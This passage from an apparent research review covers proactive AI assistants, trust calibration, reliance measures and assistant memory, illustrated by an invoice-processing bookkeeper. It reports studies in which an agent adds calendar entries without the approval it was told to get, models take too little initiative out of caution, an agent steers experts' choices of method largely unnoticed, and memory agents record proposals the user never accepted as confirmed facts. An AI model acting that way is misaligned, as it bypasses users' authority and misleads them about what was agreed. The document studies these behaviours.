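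The system's probability estimate can also be wrong. Suppose the assistant puts the chance that the bookkeeper wants a letter at 0.9, but she wants one on only 60% of such occasions. It will write the letter, which gains nothing on average, whereas asking would have gained 1.4. Mistakes like this don't cancel out, because the system acts on its highest estimates, many of which will be too high. The assistant can't fully correct its estimates from her reactions, because if she dismisses an offer, she may not have wanted help, or she may have wanted it ten minutes later. If the assistant stays silent, it gets no reaction to learn from.

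Some harms don't lead to complaints either. Suppose the assistant regularly suggests checking the printing firm's bills, and she finds small errors in them. She may be pleased with it while a courier overcharges her every month, because the suggestions have drawn her attention away from the courier's bills. If the system's success were measured by how often she accepted its suggestions, this would count as good help.

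### Letting the system open the conversation

Some people don't ask for help because they can't say what they want. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (Xie and Qi, 2026) studied this problem with people browsing a social media feed. In preliminary interviews, all 12 participants said their feeds became repetitive, but nine had trouble saying what they wanted instead.

Xie and Qi then built an assistant that summarised the feed, for example as 75% food and fashion, and offered a few options to click on, such as more travel posts or a surprise. They compared it with a chat panel that used the same AI model but showed only "How can I help you?" and waited. Fourteen people used each version for 15 minutes, after trying an ordinary feed and a search box. Ratings were out of 7.

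| | System opened the conversation | User opened the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Categories of post explored | 7.4 | 4.1 |
| People who used the assistant within five minutes | 14 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Perceived effort | 2.74 | 4.52 |
| Acceptability of how proactive the assistant was | 5.61 | 4.18 |
| Perceived control | 5.14 | 4.89 |

Of the seven who didn't open the chat in the first five minutes, four said they hadn't known what to say and three hadn't noticed the icon. So having the system start the conversation seems to help people who have only a vague wish for something different.

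Xie and Qi found no statistically significant difference in perceived control (*p* = 0.51) and conclude that the AI's speaking first didn't make people feel less in control. The study was too small to support that conclusion. With 14 people in each group, the averages and spreads they report are compatible with anything from about half a point less control to one point more when the AI spoke first.

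The study is also weaker evidence about initiative than it first appears. A button appeared after someone had scrolled past about 20 posts, and the assistant began the chat only after they tapped it. The feed didn't change until they chose a direction, and then each refresh changed only 20–30% of the posts. In the first table's terms, this was a notification followed by suggestions, so people had good reason to feel in control. The chat that waited for people to start also lacked the clickable options, which may account for much of the difference. A fairer test would give both groups the same options and vary only who started the chat.

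The acceptability scores are also hard to compare because the questions included whether the AI had intervened at an appropriate time, and in the waiting chat it never intervened. A low score there may just mean that people wanted it to speak up, as 11 of the 14 later said they did.

In the preliminary study, nine of the 12 participants preferred an assistant that commented after several minutes of browsing to one that waited for a request or one that commented after every refresh. One participant compared the last of these to someone looking over their shoulder. Participants wanted the assistant to take less initiative when they were concentrating, for instance when comparing products before a purchase. Most of the bookkeeper's day is closer to this kind of concentrated work than to idle browsing.

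### Observing without taking part

To choose a good moment to step in, a system needs to know what the person is doing. *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (Khan, Ali and Huang, 2026) separates what a system may observe from how far it may take part, instead of combining them in one setting that runs from "off" to "very proactive".

Khan and colleagues first had a researcher pose as an AI assistant while 14 people explored a public dashboard about fatal police use of force in the United States. The researcher made 70 unprompted contributions, and people took up 38 of them. They used these cases to design SpotMe, a browser extension that tracks the screen and the user's speech, mouse and keyboard. Every 15 seconds, it reviews the previous 30 seconds and then stays silent, asks whether the user wants help, or helps directly.

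SpotMe's instructions adapt Horvitz's reasoning. They tell the AI model to weigh the strength of the evidence, the likely benefit of intervening, and the harm that silence or intervening could do. For example, when someone said that 70% of the incidents involved Black people but the chart showed 35%, SpotMe could correct them directly because the evidence was strong and the misreading serious. SpotMe makes these choices up to 240 times an hour. At that rate, if it wrongly spoke up even 2% of the time, it would interrupt someone about five times an hour.

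Sixteen people used SpotMe in sessions of about 90 minutes. They first received its help, then inspected a record of its decisions, including some to stay silent, and finally chose their own settings. Seven let it help directly, four required it to ask first, and two wanted it to stay silent until they asked for help. The other three said it depended on the situation.

Nine of the 16 participants left all three kinds of observation switched on, but four of them still restricted SpotMe to asking or staying silent. One participant wanted to explore alone first but have SpotMe already know the context when asked. So people who want fewer interruptions may still be willing to let a system observe them.

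These participants risked very little by making that choice, though, because they used the researcher's computer, which had none of their own files or messages on it. The bookkeeper would have to let the software see the payroll and hear a colleague at the next desk discuss a medical appointment. One participant foresaw this problem and wanted SpotMe to filter out a private conversation with her husband, but she could only turn listening on or off.

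The record of silent decisions seems to have been useful. Before seeing it, some people thought that a quiet SpotMe was slow or waiting for a question. Afterwards, they understood that it had decided not to help, and some disagreed with particular decisions. One told it, "Don't stay silent next time." The record didn't always explain how SpotMe inferred from mouse movements that somebody was confused. People also had to change the settings to affect what SpotMe did next, because disagreeing with an entry had no effect.

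Being observed also changed how some people worked. One highlighted text on purpose because SpotMe registered clicks, and another began asking leading questions to get a response. Three more expected extra effort if they switched a channel off. Khan and colleagues call the effort of making oneself understandable to the system "legibility work", which would not be included in a count of interruptions.

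A few participants worried less about the timing of SpotMe's suggestions than about their content. Help with a stuck filter just gets a person back to work, but a suggestion about what a pattern means, or where to look next, can shape their conclusions. One participant switched off SpotMe's interpretations for this reason. Another kept them on but called them a "double-edged sword", because being pointed towards one state could bias what she looked at. People may have been unusually alert to this because police killings are such a contested subject. The bookkeeper might not think that a suggestion to check the printing firm first influences her judgement.

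### Going too far, or not far enough

A system can choose a useful task and do it correctly, but still go further than the person allowed. Oh and colleagues tested how this affects trust among 30 students and professionals familiar with AI agents. Participants imagined they were the user, read records of an agent's work over a simulated week, and rated their trust from 1 to 5 at three points.

In one record, the user of a language-learning assistant says that it must always get confirmation before adding a review session to the calendar. On day 2, the assistant finds a free slot, proposes a session and waits for approval. On day 4, it adds a session without asking and reports this afterward. The assistant initiates both actions, but only the second exceeds its authority, even though the slot is free and the session is suitable.

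Across the records, trust fell by an average of 1.86 points when an agent that had respected the user's wishes stopped doing so. It rose by 1.27 points when an agent that had ignored them began to comply. When an agent complied, lapsed and complied again, trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, even though participants rated the last action as highly appropriate. The work was correct throughout, so bad results didn't cause the fall in trust.

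Agents could also do too little on their own, such as by asking about work the user had fully delegated, but people minded this less than agents acting without required approval. When the user required approval, 68% of choices favoured an agent that asked first but left out a detail over one that did everything correctly without asking. When the user had delegated the whole task, 85% favoured an agent that did everything correctly but asked unnecessarily over one that went straight ahead but did a less complete job.

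These figures describe how people judged a story, rather than how they reacted to an unwanted entry in their own calendar. The survey also reminded participants of their earlier rating before asking for a new one, which may have exaggerated the changes. The user in the calendar story had just repeated the instruction, so the breach was unusually clear. The system then took only one good action after the lapse, which left very little time to regain trust.

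Oh and colleagues also asked about systems doing the work later, instead of staying silent, asking or acting immediately. Participants would accept correct help that competed with their current task in only 27% of cases. They would accept help prepared while they were inactive in 98% of cases, even if they had to correct it the next morning. Even when immediate help would take only ten minutes to review and delay nothing, 64% preferred to have it later. If the bookkeeper is closing the month's accounts, the assistant could prepare its query to the printing firm overnight and leave it for her to send or delete.

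Current AI models aren't good at judging how much initiative to take. Oh and colleagues tested nine of them with simulated users who each had preferences about which tasks needed approval. Claude Opus 5 did best, but matched the preferred level of initiative only 52% of the time. The models did better with users who liked to review things than with those who wanted to delegate, so many of their errors were too cautious. Other AI models that judged the results gave fairly high trust scores to agents that did good work but took the wrong level of initiative. A developer who relied on such judges could easily miss the behaviour that human participants objected to most.

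### Permission before the conversation starts

A system that speaks unprompted can do harm just by revealing private information. For *Privacy Perceptions in Robot-Assisted Well-Being Coaching*, Nilgar, Dietrich and Van Laerhoven (2025) showed 200 people online four short videos in which a robot assists a human coach. The client has given the robot access to data from an activity tracker. During the session, the robot reveals that the client was probably exercising on Friday morning. It also reveals that the client may have been intimate with someone on Tuesday, which it infers from a raised heart rate and a calendar entry marked "date night".

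The videos varied in three ways: whether the robot explained beforehand what it had inferred, whether it asked the client's permission to share it, and whether it spoke up unasked or waited for the coach's question. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated how appropriately the robot treated the client's privacy and how much they trusted it.

| Explained its inferences | Asked permission | Spoke up unasked | Privacy | Trust |
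|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | 2.77 | 3.96 |
| Yes | No | No | 2.94 | 4.10 |
| No | Yes | No | 4.17 | 4.46 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 4.75 | 4.81 |

The two robots that asked permission got clearly higher privacy ratings. Explaining the inferences without asking permission seems to have helped very little, perhaps because people learned what was about to be revealed but had no way to prevent it.

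The study can't isolate the effect of the robot speaking up unasked. Three factors with two settings each make eight combinations, but participants saw only four. In these four, the robot spoke up unasked whenever it both explained and asked permission or did neither, and never when it did only one. An apparent benefit from speaking up could therefore come from explanation and permission working especially well together. Nilgar and colleagues found no evidence that speaking up unasked lowered the privacy ratings, but their design couldn't have separated such an effect from the effect of combining explanation and permission.

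The best-rated robot spoke up without being asked, so people don't necessarily object to a system taking the initiative once they have set its limits. The robot also asked for permission at a good time, before the session, when the client was alone with it. Asking in front of the coach whether to mention Tuesday night would itself have revealed something. Even so, half the participants wanted the robot to ask again during the session, and nearly all the others wanted it to ask only beforehand.

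### Beyond the first session

None of these experiments followed people using a released assistant in their own work. Participants browsed for 15 minutes, used a research prototype for 90 minutes, or judged stories and videos. The Office Assistant's first offer would also have done well under these conditions. Xie and Qi acknowledge that novelty may have improved their results, and Khan and colleagues don't claim that their participants' settings would last.

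Little field evidence has been published on proactive assistants that have been released. Khan and colleagues cite a five-day field study by Kuo and others of programmers using proactive AI. In five days, people can start ignoring a kind of suggestion, but the study may be too short to show whether they would switch the assistant off after three months.

Longer studies will need suitable measures. Zargham and colleagues point out that researchers have validated common usability questionnaires only for systems that wait for a request. The questionnaires tend not to measure whether an interruption was well timed or whether the user had consented to it. The share of offers that people accept isn't an adequate measure either. The bookkeeper might dismiss nineteen messages about slightly high bills and act on the twentieth, which warns her that a supplier's new bank details are fraudulent. Her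 5% acceptance rate could mean that the assistant is useful or that she will ignore its next warning.

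## How trust forms, changes and is measured over repeated use

A bookkeeper has some trust in her new invoice assistant before it has read a single invoice. Over the following months, her trust changes with what she sees it do, and affects how much she checks its work. Researchers can ask her how much she trusts the assistant. Finding out whether she relies on it in the right cases is harder, because they also need to know when it was wrong.

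### Trust before any experience

In a 2015 review of studies published between 2002 and 2013, Hoff and Bashir divided trust in automation into three layers. Jieun Lee's *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020) uses these layers to explain what people bring to their first encounter with a machine. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation. Situational trust varies with things like workload, risk and mood. Learned trust comes from knowledge of the system, and some of it exists before first use, because people have heard of the brand or used something similar.

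The bookkeeper may be wary of new software in general but glad of any help in the last week of the month. A friend at another firm has recommended the assistant, and according to its brochure, it reads 99% of invoices correctly. She has no evidence yet of how well it reads her own invoices.

What people hear about an automated system before using it can change how they behave. Jieun Lee describes a study of automated driving in which drivers whose introduction encouraged trust paid less attention than the others. People who expect a system to be perfect may also stop using it when it makes a mistake.

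According to Lee and See, a person's general disposition to trust matters most while the situation is ambiguous, and less as the relationship develops. Trusting people aren't necessarily gullible. Lee and See report an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53% of its failures, compared with 19% for low scorers. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do. A firm's most sceptical employee might therefore not be the best person to supervise an automated assistant.

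### Performance, process and purpose

Once people start using a system, they can draw on three kinds of evidence about it, which Lee and See call performance, process and purpose.

Performance is what the system does and has done. If the assistant handled 400 invoices last month and the bookkeeper found three mistakes, that is evidence about performance. Process is how the system works. She might learn that it compares each invoice with the order, so it can't detect when somebody ordered the wrong thing. Purpose is why the designers built it and whether she is using it for that. If they built it to handle invoices for goods with an order number, she has less reason to trust it with a lawyer's hourly fees.

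People also infer one kind of evidence from another. After a year of correct payments to the printing firm, the bookkeeper may conclude that the assistant checks quantities carefully. But if the firm never billed the wrong quantity that year, the assistant had no wrong quantities to catch, and the bookkeeper can't tell from the record how carefully it checks.

Lee and See say that trust resting on a single basis can be fragile, while trust with several bases tends to be more stable. Someone who knows only that an invoice-processing assistant has a good record has little basis for deciding how far to trust it after a week of errors. If she also knows that it reads scanned pages, and that the office scanner has started leaving a grey stripe down the middle, she can doubt its work on scans and still trust it with invoices that arrive as electronic files.

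### Resolution and specificity

Resolution, or how much trust varies with differences in capability, matters when people compare systems. Suppose the firm tries three invoice readers that get 70%, 85% and 99% of invoices right, and the bookkeeper rates her trust in them as 6, 6.5 and 7 out of 10. She ranks them correctly, but her ratings are so close that she would probably check the worst one only slightly more than the best.

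Trust also needs to be specific to the kind of invoice, and a single accuracy figure such as the brochure's 99% doesn't show how accuracy varies between kinds. If 95% of the firm's invoices are printed and the assistant reads 99.9% of those correctly, it can misread 18% of the handwritten ones and still be 99% accurate overall. A bookkeeper who expects 99% accuracy on every invoice is well calibrated on average but trusts the assistant far too much with handwritten ones.

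Reliability can also vary over time. In the week after the sales tax rate changes, the assistant may apply the old rate to some invoices, so she should trust its tax figures less until it has the new rate. She can do this only if she knows about the problem, so an interface that reports errors by type and date would help her much more than a single accuracy score.

### The pasteurisation experiments

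The classic experiments on how trust changes used a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. Operators had to pump raw milk through a heater at the right temperature. Milk that was too cool went round again, and milk that was too hot spoiled. Operators could adjust the equipment themselves or leave it to automatic controllers, and they rated their trust as they worked. Lewandowsky and colleagues later used the same kind of plant to compare human and automatic partners.

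In *Trust in Automation. Part II* (1996), Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray reported that operators based their trust mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence reduced trust, even when the fault didn't affect the plant's output. Distrust in one function of a component spread to its other functions, but not to a separate component. In Lee and See's terms, trust was specific to the component but not to its functions. A bookkeeper who thinks this way would stop trusting the assistant's arithmetic after it misread a name, but wouldn't trust the firm's separate payroll software any less.

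Muir and Moray also found that operators used automation more when they trusted it, and monitored it less. Monitoring less saves effort, but it also leaves operators with less evidence that could correct their trust. Suppose the assistant makes mistakes in 1% of 400 invoices a month. If the bookkeeper checks them all, she finds about four errors. If she checks one in fifty, she looks at eight invoices and can expect to find an error about once a year. Even if the error rate rises to 5%, with the same checks she has about a two-in-three chance of seeing no errors in a given month.

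John Lee and Moray studied how trust responds to faults in the same kind of plant. In their 1992 experiment, as Jieun Lee recounts it, trust fell when a fault appeared, then partly recovered while the fault continued. People can often work around a fault once they know about it. The bookkeeper's assistant still misreads handwritten delivery notes after eight months, but this troubles her less now because she reads those notes herself.

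### Trust compared with self-confidence

An operator who distrusts an automatic controller may still use it if they think they would do worse themselves. In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1994), Lee and Moray therefore asked operators to rate their trust in three automatic controllers and their confidence in controlling the plant by hand. In general, operators used automatic control when their trust exceeded their self-confidence, and manual control when it didn't. A model based on these two ratings over time and each operator's leaning towards manual or automatic control accounted for 61% to 87% of the variation in use of the three controllers.

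Comparing people's trust in a system with their confidence in their own skill predicts their behaviour better than trust alone, because the same amount of trust can lead to opposite choices. For example, a bookkeeper might rate her trust in an automated assistant at 6 out of 10 for both domestic and Polish invoices. If she rates her own skill at 8 for domestic invoices and 3 for Polish ones, she will tend to do the domestic invoices herself and leave the Polish ones to the assistant.

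People can also come to rely on a system more without trusting it more. Someone who no longer practises a task may lose confidence in doing it by hand and so rely on the system more. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the loss of confidence matches a real loss of skill, because people can misjudge their own ability as well as the system's.

### A partial failure to replicate

According to research that Lee and See summarise, trust between people rests first on predictability (being able to anticipate what the other person will do), then on dependability (consistent behaviour), and finally on faith that the other person can be relied on in general. Muir expected trust in machines to develop in a similar way, but her experiments with Moray pointed to the reverse order, with faith mattering most at the start. One possible reason is that a new user has no record of the machine's behaviour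 from which to judge its predictability.

Jieun Lee reprogrammed the pasteurisation plant and repeated the experiment with 12 male students. She then tested a partly automated car in a driving simulator, and later ran the plant experiment again with engineering students. Dependability was generally the best predictor of trust throughout, which contradicts Muir and Moray's order. But she confirmed that trust grows with use, and that error-free operation can restore it after a fault.

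She attributes the difference to changes in society, since people now meet automation everywhere and expect it to be dependable. She may be right, but the small samples could also explain it. Someone who finds a pump dependable will usually also find it predictable and have faith in it. When three ratings are this closely correlated, a few participants can determine which one comes out as the best predictor. The finding that competence and faults matter is better supported than any claim about the order of stages.

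### How quickly trust settles

In a 2017 experiment, Yu, Conway and colleagues, in *User Trust Dynamics*, tracked how trust changed from one decision to the next. Twenty-one people, mostly students, inspected drinking glasses with the help of a simulated quality monitor, which showed a red light when it judged a glass faulty. For each glass, participants chose to pass or examine it, saw its actual condition, and then rated their trust in the monitor. Each participant inspected 30 glasses with each of four monitors. The first monitor was always right, and the other three, which came in random order, were right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time.

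By the last five glasses, average trust closely followed the monitors' accuracy. It settled after 13 glasses for the perfect monitor, after 20 to 25 for the 90% and 80% monitors, and after 26 for the 70% one.

Yu and colleagues found that failures changed trust more than successes did. On a scale from 0 to 1, trust fell by 0.17 after a single failure, while five correct results in a row raised it by only about 0.2. They also found that changes in trust generally became smaller as people got to know a monitor, a pattern they call the inertia of trust.

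Both results are consistent with people being reasonable, because someone who only kept count of successes and failures would show the same pattern. Suppose a monitor has been right on eight glasses out of ten. One more success raises its success rate from 80% to 81.8%, a rise of 1.8 points, while a failure lowers it to 72.7%, a fall of 7.3 points. If it has been right on 80 glasses out of 100, a success adds 0.2 points and a failure subtracts 0.8. In both cases a failure changes the rate about four times as much as a success does, and each new result changes it less as the record grows.

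A simple tally doesn't explain the effect of several failures in a row, because in a tally each further failure would lower trust a little less. Two failures in a row lowered trust by 0.32 and three lowered it by 0.58, so the third had a larger effect than either of the first two. People may have taken the third failure as a sign that the monitor had broken, often a sensible conclusion outside a laboratory. But three failures in a row must have been rare, so the 0.58 figure is probably based on few cases.

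The experiment also shows how calibrated trust can lead to poor decisions. Participants had no information about a glass except the light. They won an imaginary 100 dollars for each right decision and lost 100 for each wrong one. If good and faulty glasses were equally common, someone who always followed the 70% monitor would expect to be right 21 times and wrong nine times, and finish 1,200 dollars ahead. Someone who overrode it on ten glasses at random would expect to finish only 400 dollars ahead. Participants rightly trusted this monitor less than the others, but they sometimes decided against it. This was underreliance, because they had no better information.

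Yu and colleagues propose that designers could infer people's trust from their behaviour instead of asking them. Once trust had settled, it correlated strongly with a reliance score, from 0.76 for the 70% monitor to 0.92 for the 90% monitor. But these correlations compare averages over all participants, smoothed over ten trials, so they are weak evidence that one person's behaviour reveals that person's trust. Someone who always did the opposite of what the monitor recommended would also be scored as fully reliant. Over all 30 trials with the 90% monitor, there was practically no correlation between trust and the score.

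### Repairing trust after an error

Suppose the assistant pays the same invoice twice. It could apologise, explain what went wrong, show that the fault has been corrected, or just go back to working properly. Any of these might restore the bookkeeper's trust, but whether she should trust it again depends on whether it will repeat the mistake.

In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!* (2023), Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert tested apologies, denials, explanations and promises from a robot that repeatedly made mistakes while working with people. None of them fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness, and denials worked worst. This seems a healthy result for a robot that keeps making mistakes, because an apology gives the user almost no information about whether it will make more.

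An explanation can be more useful if it says when the error will recur. If the assistant explains that it paid an invoice twice because the supplier sent it as both a scan and an electronic file, the bookkeeper knows which payments to check. But explanations can also lead people to trust a system more than they should. In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues had students look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs with the help of an automated aid. After seeing the aid make mistakes, participants distrusted even reliable aids, but those who had been told why the aid might err trusted and relied on it more, even when it didn't deserve it.

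If the assistant shows her the correction, she can test it. The assistant could rerun last quarter's invoices under the new rule and list every payment the rule would have stopped. If the list contains the duplicate and no legitimate payments, she has evidence that the rule fixes the fault, but she still doesn't know whether it will cause problems elsewhere.

Renewed good performance is the most natural way to repair trust, but its effect has varied across experiments. Jieun Lee cites work by Moray and colleagues in which trust came back slowly after a fault, and studies of automated driving in which it recovered fully. In one of the driving studies, the "error" was a request that the driver take over because the system had reached its limits, and trust fell only briefly. Drivers may have regained trust sooner because the request showed that the system could detect its own failure.

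Trust may recover too early. If the assistant makes a mistake on one invoice in a hundred, it has a 74% chance of getting the next 30 right even if nobody has fixed it. Thirty correct invoices would reassure most people, but they are very weak evidence of a repair. She would need to see about 300 in a row before an unrepaired assistant had less than a 5% chance of doing as well. The participants in the glass experiment could learn a monitor's accuracy within 30 trials because it failed often and they saw every failure immediately. Office software may fail rarely, and some of its failures are discovered only when a supplier complains.

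Repair can restore trust even when that trust isn't warranted. To tell whether restored trust is warranted, researchers would have to repair trust in two systems, only one of which has improved, and see whether people come to rely on that one more.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

A trust questionnaire records a person's attitude, usually towards the system as a whole, but not whether they accept its good advice and reject its bad advice. Schemmer and colleagues, in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023), measure these two behaviours separately. As in the loan experiment by He and colleagues, the person decides once alone and again after seeing the advice. Schemmer and colleagues count only the cases where the person's first decision differed from the system's advice and one of the two was right.

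Suppose a bookkeeper decides whether to pay or query each of 60 invoices. In 40 cases she is wrong at first and the system is right. She switches to the right answer in 30 of them, so her first ratio is 30/40, or 0.75. In the other 20 she is right at first and the system is wrong. She keeps her answer in eight of them, so her second ratio is 8/20, or 0.40.

The bookkeeper's final answer agrees with the system in 42 of the 60 cases, or 70%. She was right to switch in 30 of those cases and wrong to switch in the other 12. A second bookkeeper could have the same agreement rate with very different results, so the rate alone doesn't show a healthy mixture of openness and independence.

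| | First bookkeeper | Second bookkeeper |
|---|---|---|
| Switched when the system was right | 30 of 40 (0.75) | 40 of 40 (1.00) |
| Held firm when the system was wrong | 8 of 20 (0.40) | 18 of 20 (0.90) |
| Final answer agrees with the system | 42 of 60 (70%) | 42 of 60 (70%) |
| Final answer is correct | 38 of 60 (63%) | 58 of 60 (97%) |

If the first bookkeeper had followed the system every time, she would have been right in 40 cases, two more than she got using her own judgement. She changed her mind 75% of the time when the system was right and 60% of the time when it was wrong, so she could barely tell its good advice from its bad. This problem shows up in the second ratio but not in the agreement rate. The loan experiment's figures for how often people kept a correct answer are also this second ratio.

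The method needs many cases with known answers. A result of eight out of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 20% to 60%, and a good system makes so few mistakes that collecting even 20 takes a long time. Asking people for a first decision may also make them more careful than they are at work. When the bookkeeper delegates a task, she makes no first decision, so researchers have to plant errors instead.

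### Experts and judgement calls

Many decisions at work have no single right answer, so these ratios can't be calculated for them. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) introduces an experiment on such decisions. The full paper, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin's *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, describes how 50 specialists in working out cause and effect from data analysed a fictional farm advice programme with an AI coding agent and recommended what to do with the programme. They had to choose, for example, whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost. For each choice, a coin flip that the participants didn't know about decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The agent then made the best honest case for that option.

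On the four decisions about method, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, where 50% would have meant the agent had no influence. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* (2026), a Romanian news report, adds that participants who had already stated a preference switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed and 6% when it agreed.

The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. According to the Italian technology site TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*, 54% of participants recommended extending the programme when the agent favoured extending it, and 36% did when it favoured ending it. This difference wasn't statistically significant at the usual threshold in the main analysis. But in an exploratory analysis, the agent's randomly assigned preferences on the four earlier decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61%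 for always guessing the more common recommendation. The experts could weigh the final numbers themselves and still reach a conclusion largely determined by the agent's choice of method.

Neither option was wrong, so this isn't overreliance in the usual sense. TecnoAndroid objects that following a persuasive and sound argument doesn't mean giving up one's independence. That is partly right, since someone with no strong view has little reason to resist a good argument. But the participants heard the agent's best case for one side, chosen by a coin flip. The experiment also compared agents that favoured different options, so it can't show whether a human colleague would have had less influence.

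Asking the participants would have given a very incomplete picture of the agent's influence. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Mediafax reports that those who followed the agent closely were about as confident as the others. According to *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, people's trust in AI didn't reliably affect how much it influenced them. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI doesn't fully capture its influence. However, the fact that so few participants mentioned the agent is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who have to justify a method normally give the reasons for it, wherever they first heard them.

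The agent may also have helped people avoid serious errors of method. Three of the 50 participants who used it made such errors, compared with six of the 11 analysts who worked without AI. But those 11 had chosen to work without it and were less experienced on average, so the difference may not be due to the agent. The researchers suggest that agents should present the best arguments for both sides, or ask for the user's view first. Asking first may not be enough, given how often people switched after stating a preference.

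Self-confidence is no more reliable as a measure. TecnoAndroid also describes five experiments with 3,132 people, in which Walter Quattrociocchi and two colleagues gave participants deliberately wrong AI suggestions on hard questions. Accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, while people's confidence in their answers nearly doubled. In Lee and Moray's comparison, self-confidence is a person's view of their own ability. If a system's advice can raise that confidence while making answers worse, the people who rely on the system most may also feel most sure of themselves.

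### Is calibration the right aim?

Erin Chiou and John Lee argue in *Trusting Automation* (2023) that research has focused too narrowly on calibrating trust. They want designers to support trusting as a process in which the person and the automation can influence each other. On this view, the system's ability to respond to people and to resolve conflicting goals may matter more than its reliability.

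The bookkeeper's disagreement with her assistant over when to pay suppliers shows a problem that calibrated trust doesn't solve. Her trust is already calibrated, because she knows the assistant will pay on the last permitted day. She needs a way to tell it that the printing firm is short of cash this month, and it needs to pay earlier or refer the conflict to the owner.

Still, a responsive system requires her to make more judgments, any of which could be wrong. If the assistant agrees to pay the printing firm early, she has to judge whether it has understood her, whether it will remember next month and whether it has permission to pay early. An assistant that politely accepted every request but carried out only half of them would seem very responsive, and she would have to check the payments to find out which half.

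## What the system remembers, and what happens when it changes

Whether the assistant pays the printing firm early again next month depends on what it has kept from this month. Within one session, it can use the text of the conversation so far. In a new session, it needs some other record of the bookkeeper's request. It may have saved the request as a short fact, such as "pay the printing firm early". It may search old conversations when the firm comes up, or read a running summary of her work before it replies. She may also have written a standing instruction, which applies to every conversation until she changes it.

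According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the details ChatGPT draws from past chats, unlike the memories a user explicitly saves, can change as it updates what is most useful to remember. So a request the bookkeeper made only in passing may disappear without anyone deleting it.

### What users can see and change

Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* and Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* describe broadly similar controls for each company's assistant. Google's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features* states that Gemini uses past chats by default.

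| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | A summary or a list of saved items, depending on the account; sources below some replies | A list of topics that the user can open | A list of saved information |
| Correct | The summary or a saved item, where the account allows it | Any topic, in the settings or by asking in a chat | Any saved item |
| Delete | Saved items, though old chats, files and connected apps may still supply the same information | Any topic, or everything at once; deleting a chat leaves its memories in place | Any saved item |
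| Switch off | Memory as a whole, or for one temporary chat | Memory as a whole, or for one incognito chat | Saved information and past chats, or one temporary chat |

Users can't always check what shaped a reply. OpenAI's summary may omit details, and its list of sources may leave out some of what influenced the answer. Google warns that Gemini's label for replies that use saved information is sometimes wrong. ChatGPT's option "Don't mention this again" reduces how often the information comes up but doesn't delete the original.

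An employer can also control an employee's memory settings. On Claude's plans for organisations, memory is off until an owner turns it on, and turning it off later permanently deletes everyone's memories. The bookkeeper could lose eight months of saved corrections this way. Claude also won't save financial account numbers, even on request, so she couldn't use its memory to check whether a supplier's bank details had changed.

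### Stored data and common ground

In *Grounding in Communication* (1991), Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan describe common ground as the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that people share and know they share. To add something to it, speakers say it and look for evidence, such as a nod or a fitting reply, that the other person has understood well enough for the purpose at hand. If the bookkeeper tells a colleague that the printing firm bills in two halves, and the colleague answers that he'll wait for the second bill, both can treat the billing arrangement as understood.

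A saved fact that the user has never seen isn't common ground between her and the assistant. If the assistant has stored "prefers to delay large payments", a bookkeeper who doesn't know this can't object to it or allow for it. She may also believe the assistant has saved something that it hasn't. The same is largely true if she could open a list of saved facts but never does. A saved fact comes closest to common ground when she wrote or confirmed it herself and can see that the assistant still has it.

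An assistant can also record an agreement that never took place. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) tested two personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, on proposals the user had never accepted. With one underlying AI model, switching on memory made the agents more likely to treat such proposals as agreed, by 14 and 11 percentage points. When the agents stored an unaccepted proposal, they recorded it as confirmed information or a fact about the user in 86–100% of cases. In the bookkeeper's office, the assistant might suggest that the firm pay its courier monthly, then record monthly payment as the bookkeeper's wish even though she changed the subject.

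Those percentages cover only the proposals that stayed in memory, so they don't show how often memory goes wrong overall. Keeping more of the conversation wouldn't solve the problem. In a comparison of memory systems, the paper classed 71% of the errors as acting despite the evidence when the full history was available.

### A rule she set or a preference it inferred

Suppose the bookkeeper once asked the assistant to hold large payments, and today she tells it to pay a repair firm 4,000 euros. What the assistant should do depends on where the hold came from.

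| Origin of the hold | What to do with today's order |
|---|---|
| In March she said, "Hold the large payments this week, we're short of cash" | Pay, because the request ended with that week |
| She has held large payments four times, and the assistant has inferred that she prefers to | Pay; it can mention the pattern, but the pattern isn't an instruction |
| She said, "Always hold large payments until I tell you to pay" | Pay this one and keep holding the others |
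| She said, "Hold large payments until I've checked the balance, even if I tell you to hurry" | Remind her of the rule and ask whether she has checked |
| The firm's owner set the hold | Refer the order to the owner |

The fourth case is the hardest because the same person gave both of the conflicting instructions. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) describes a programmer who wanted to learn how to design the software, and so told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for a complete piece of code, the assistant refused, and the programmer was delighted. The same refusal might have been infuriating if the programmer had faced a deadline that afternoon. Anyone who sets a rule to restrain themselves later should also say how they can lift it.

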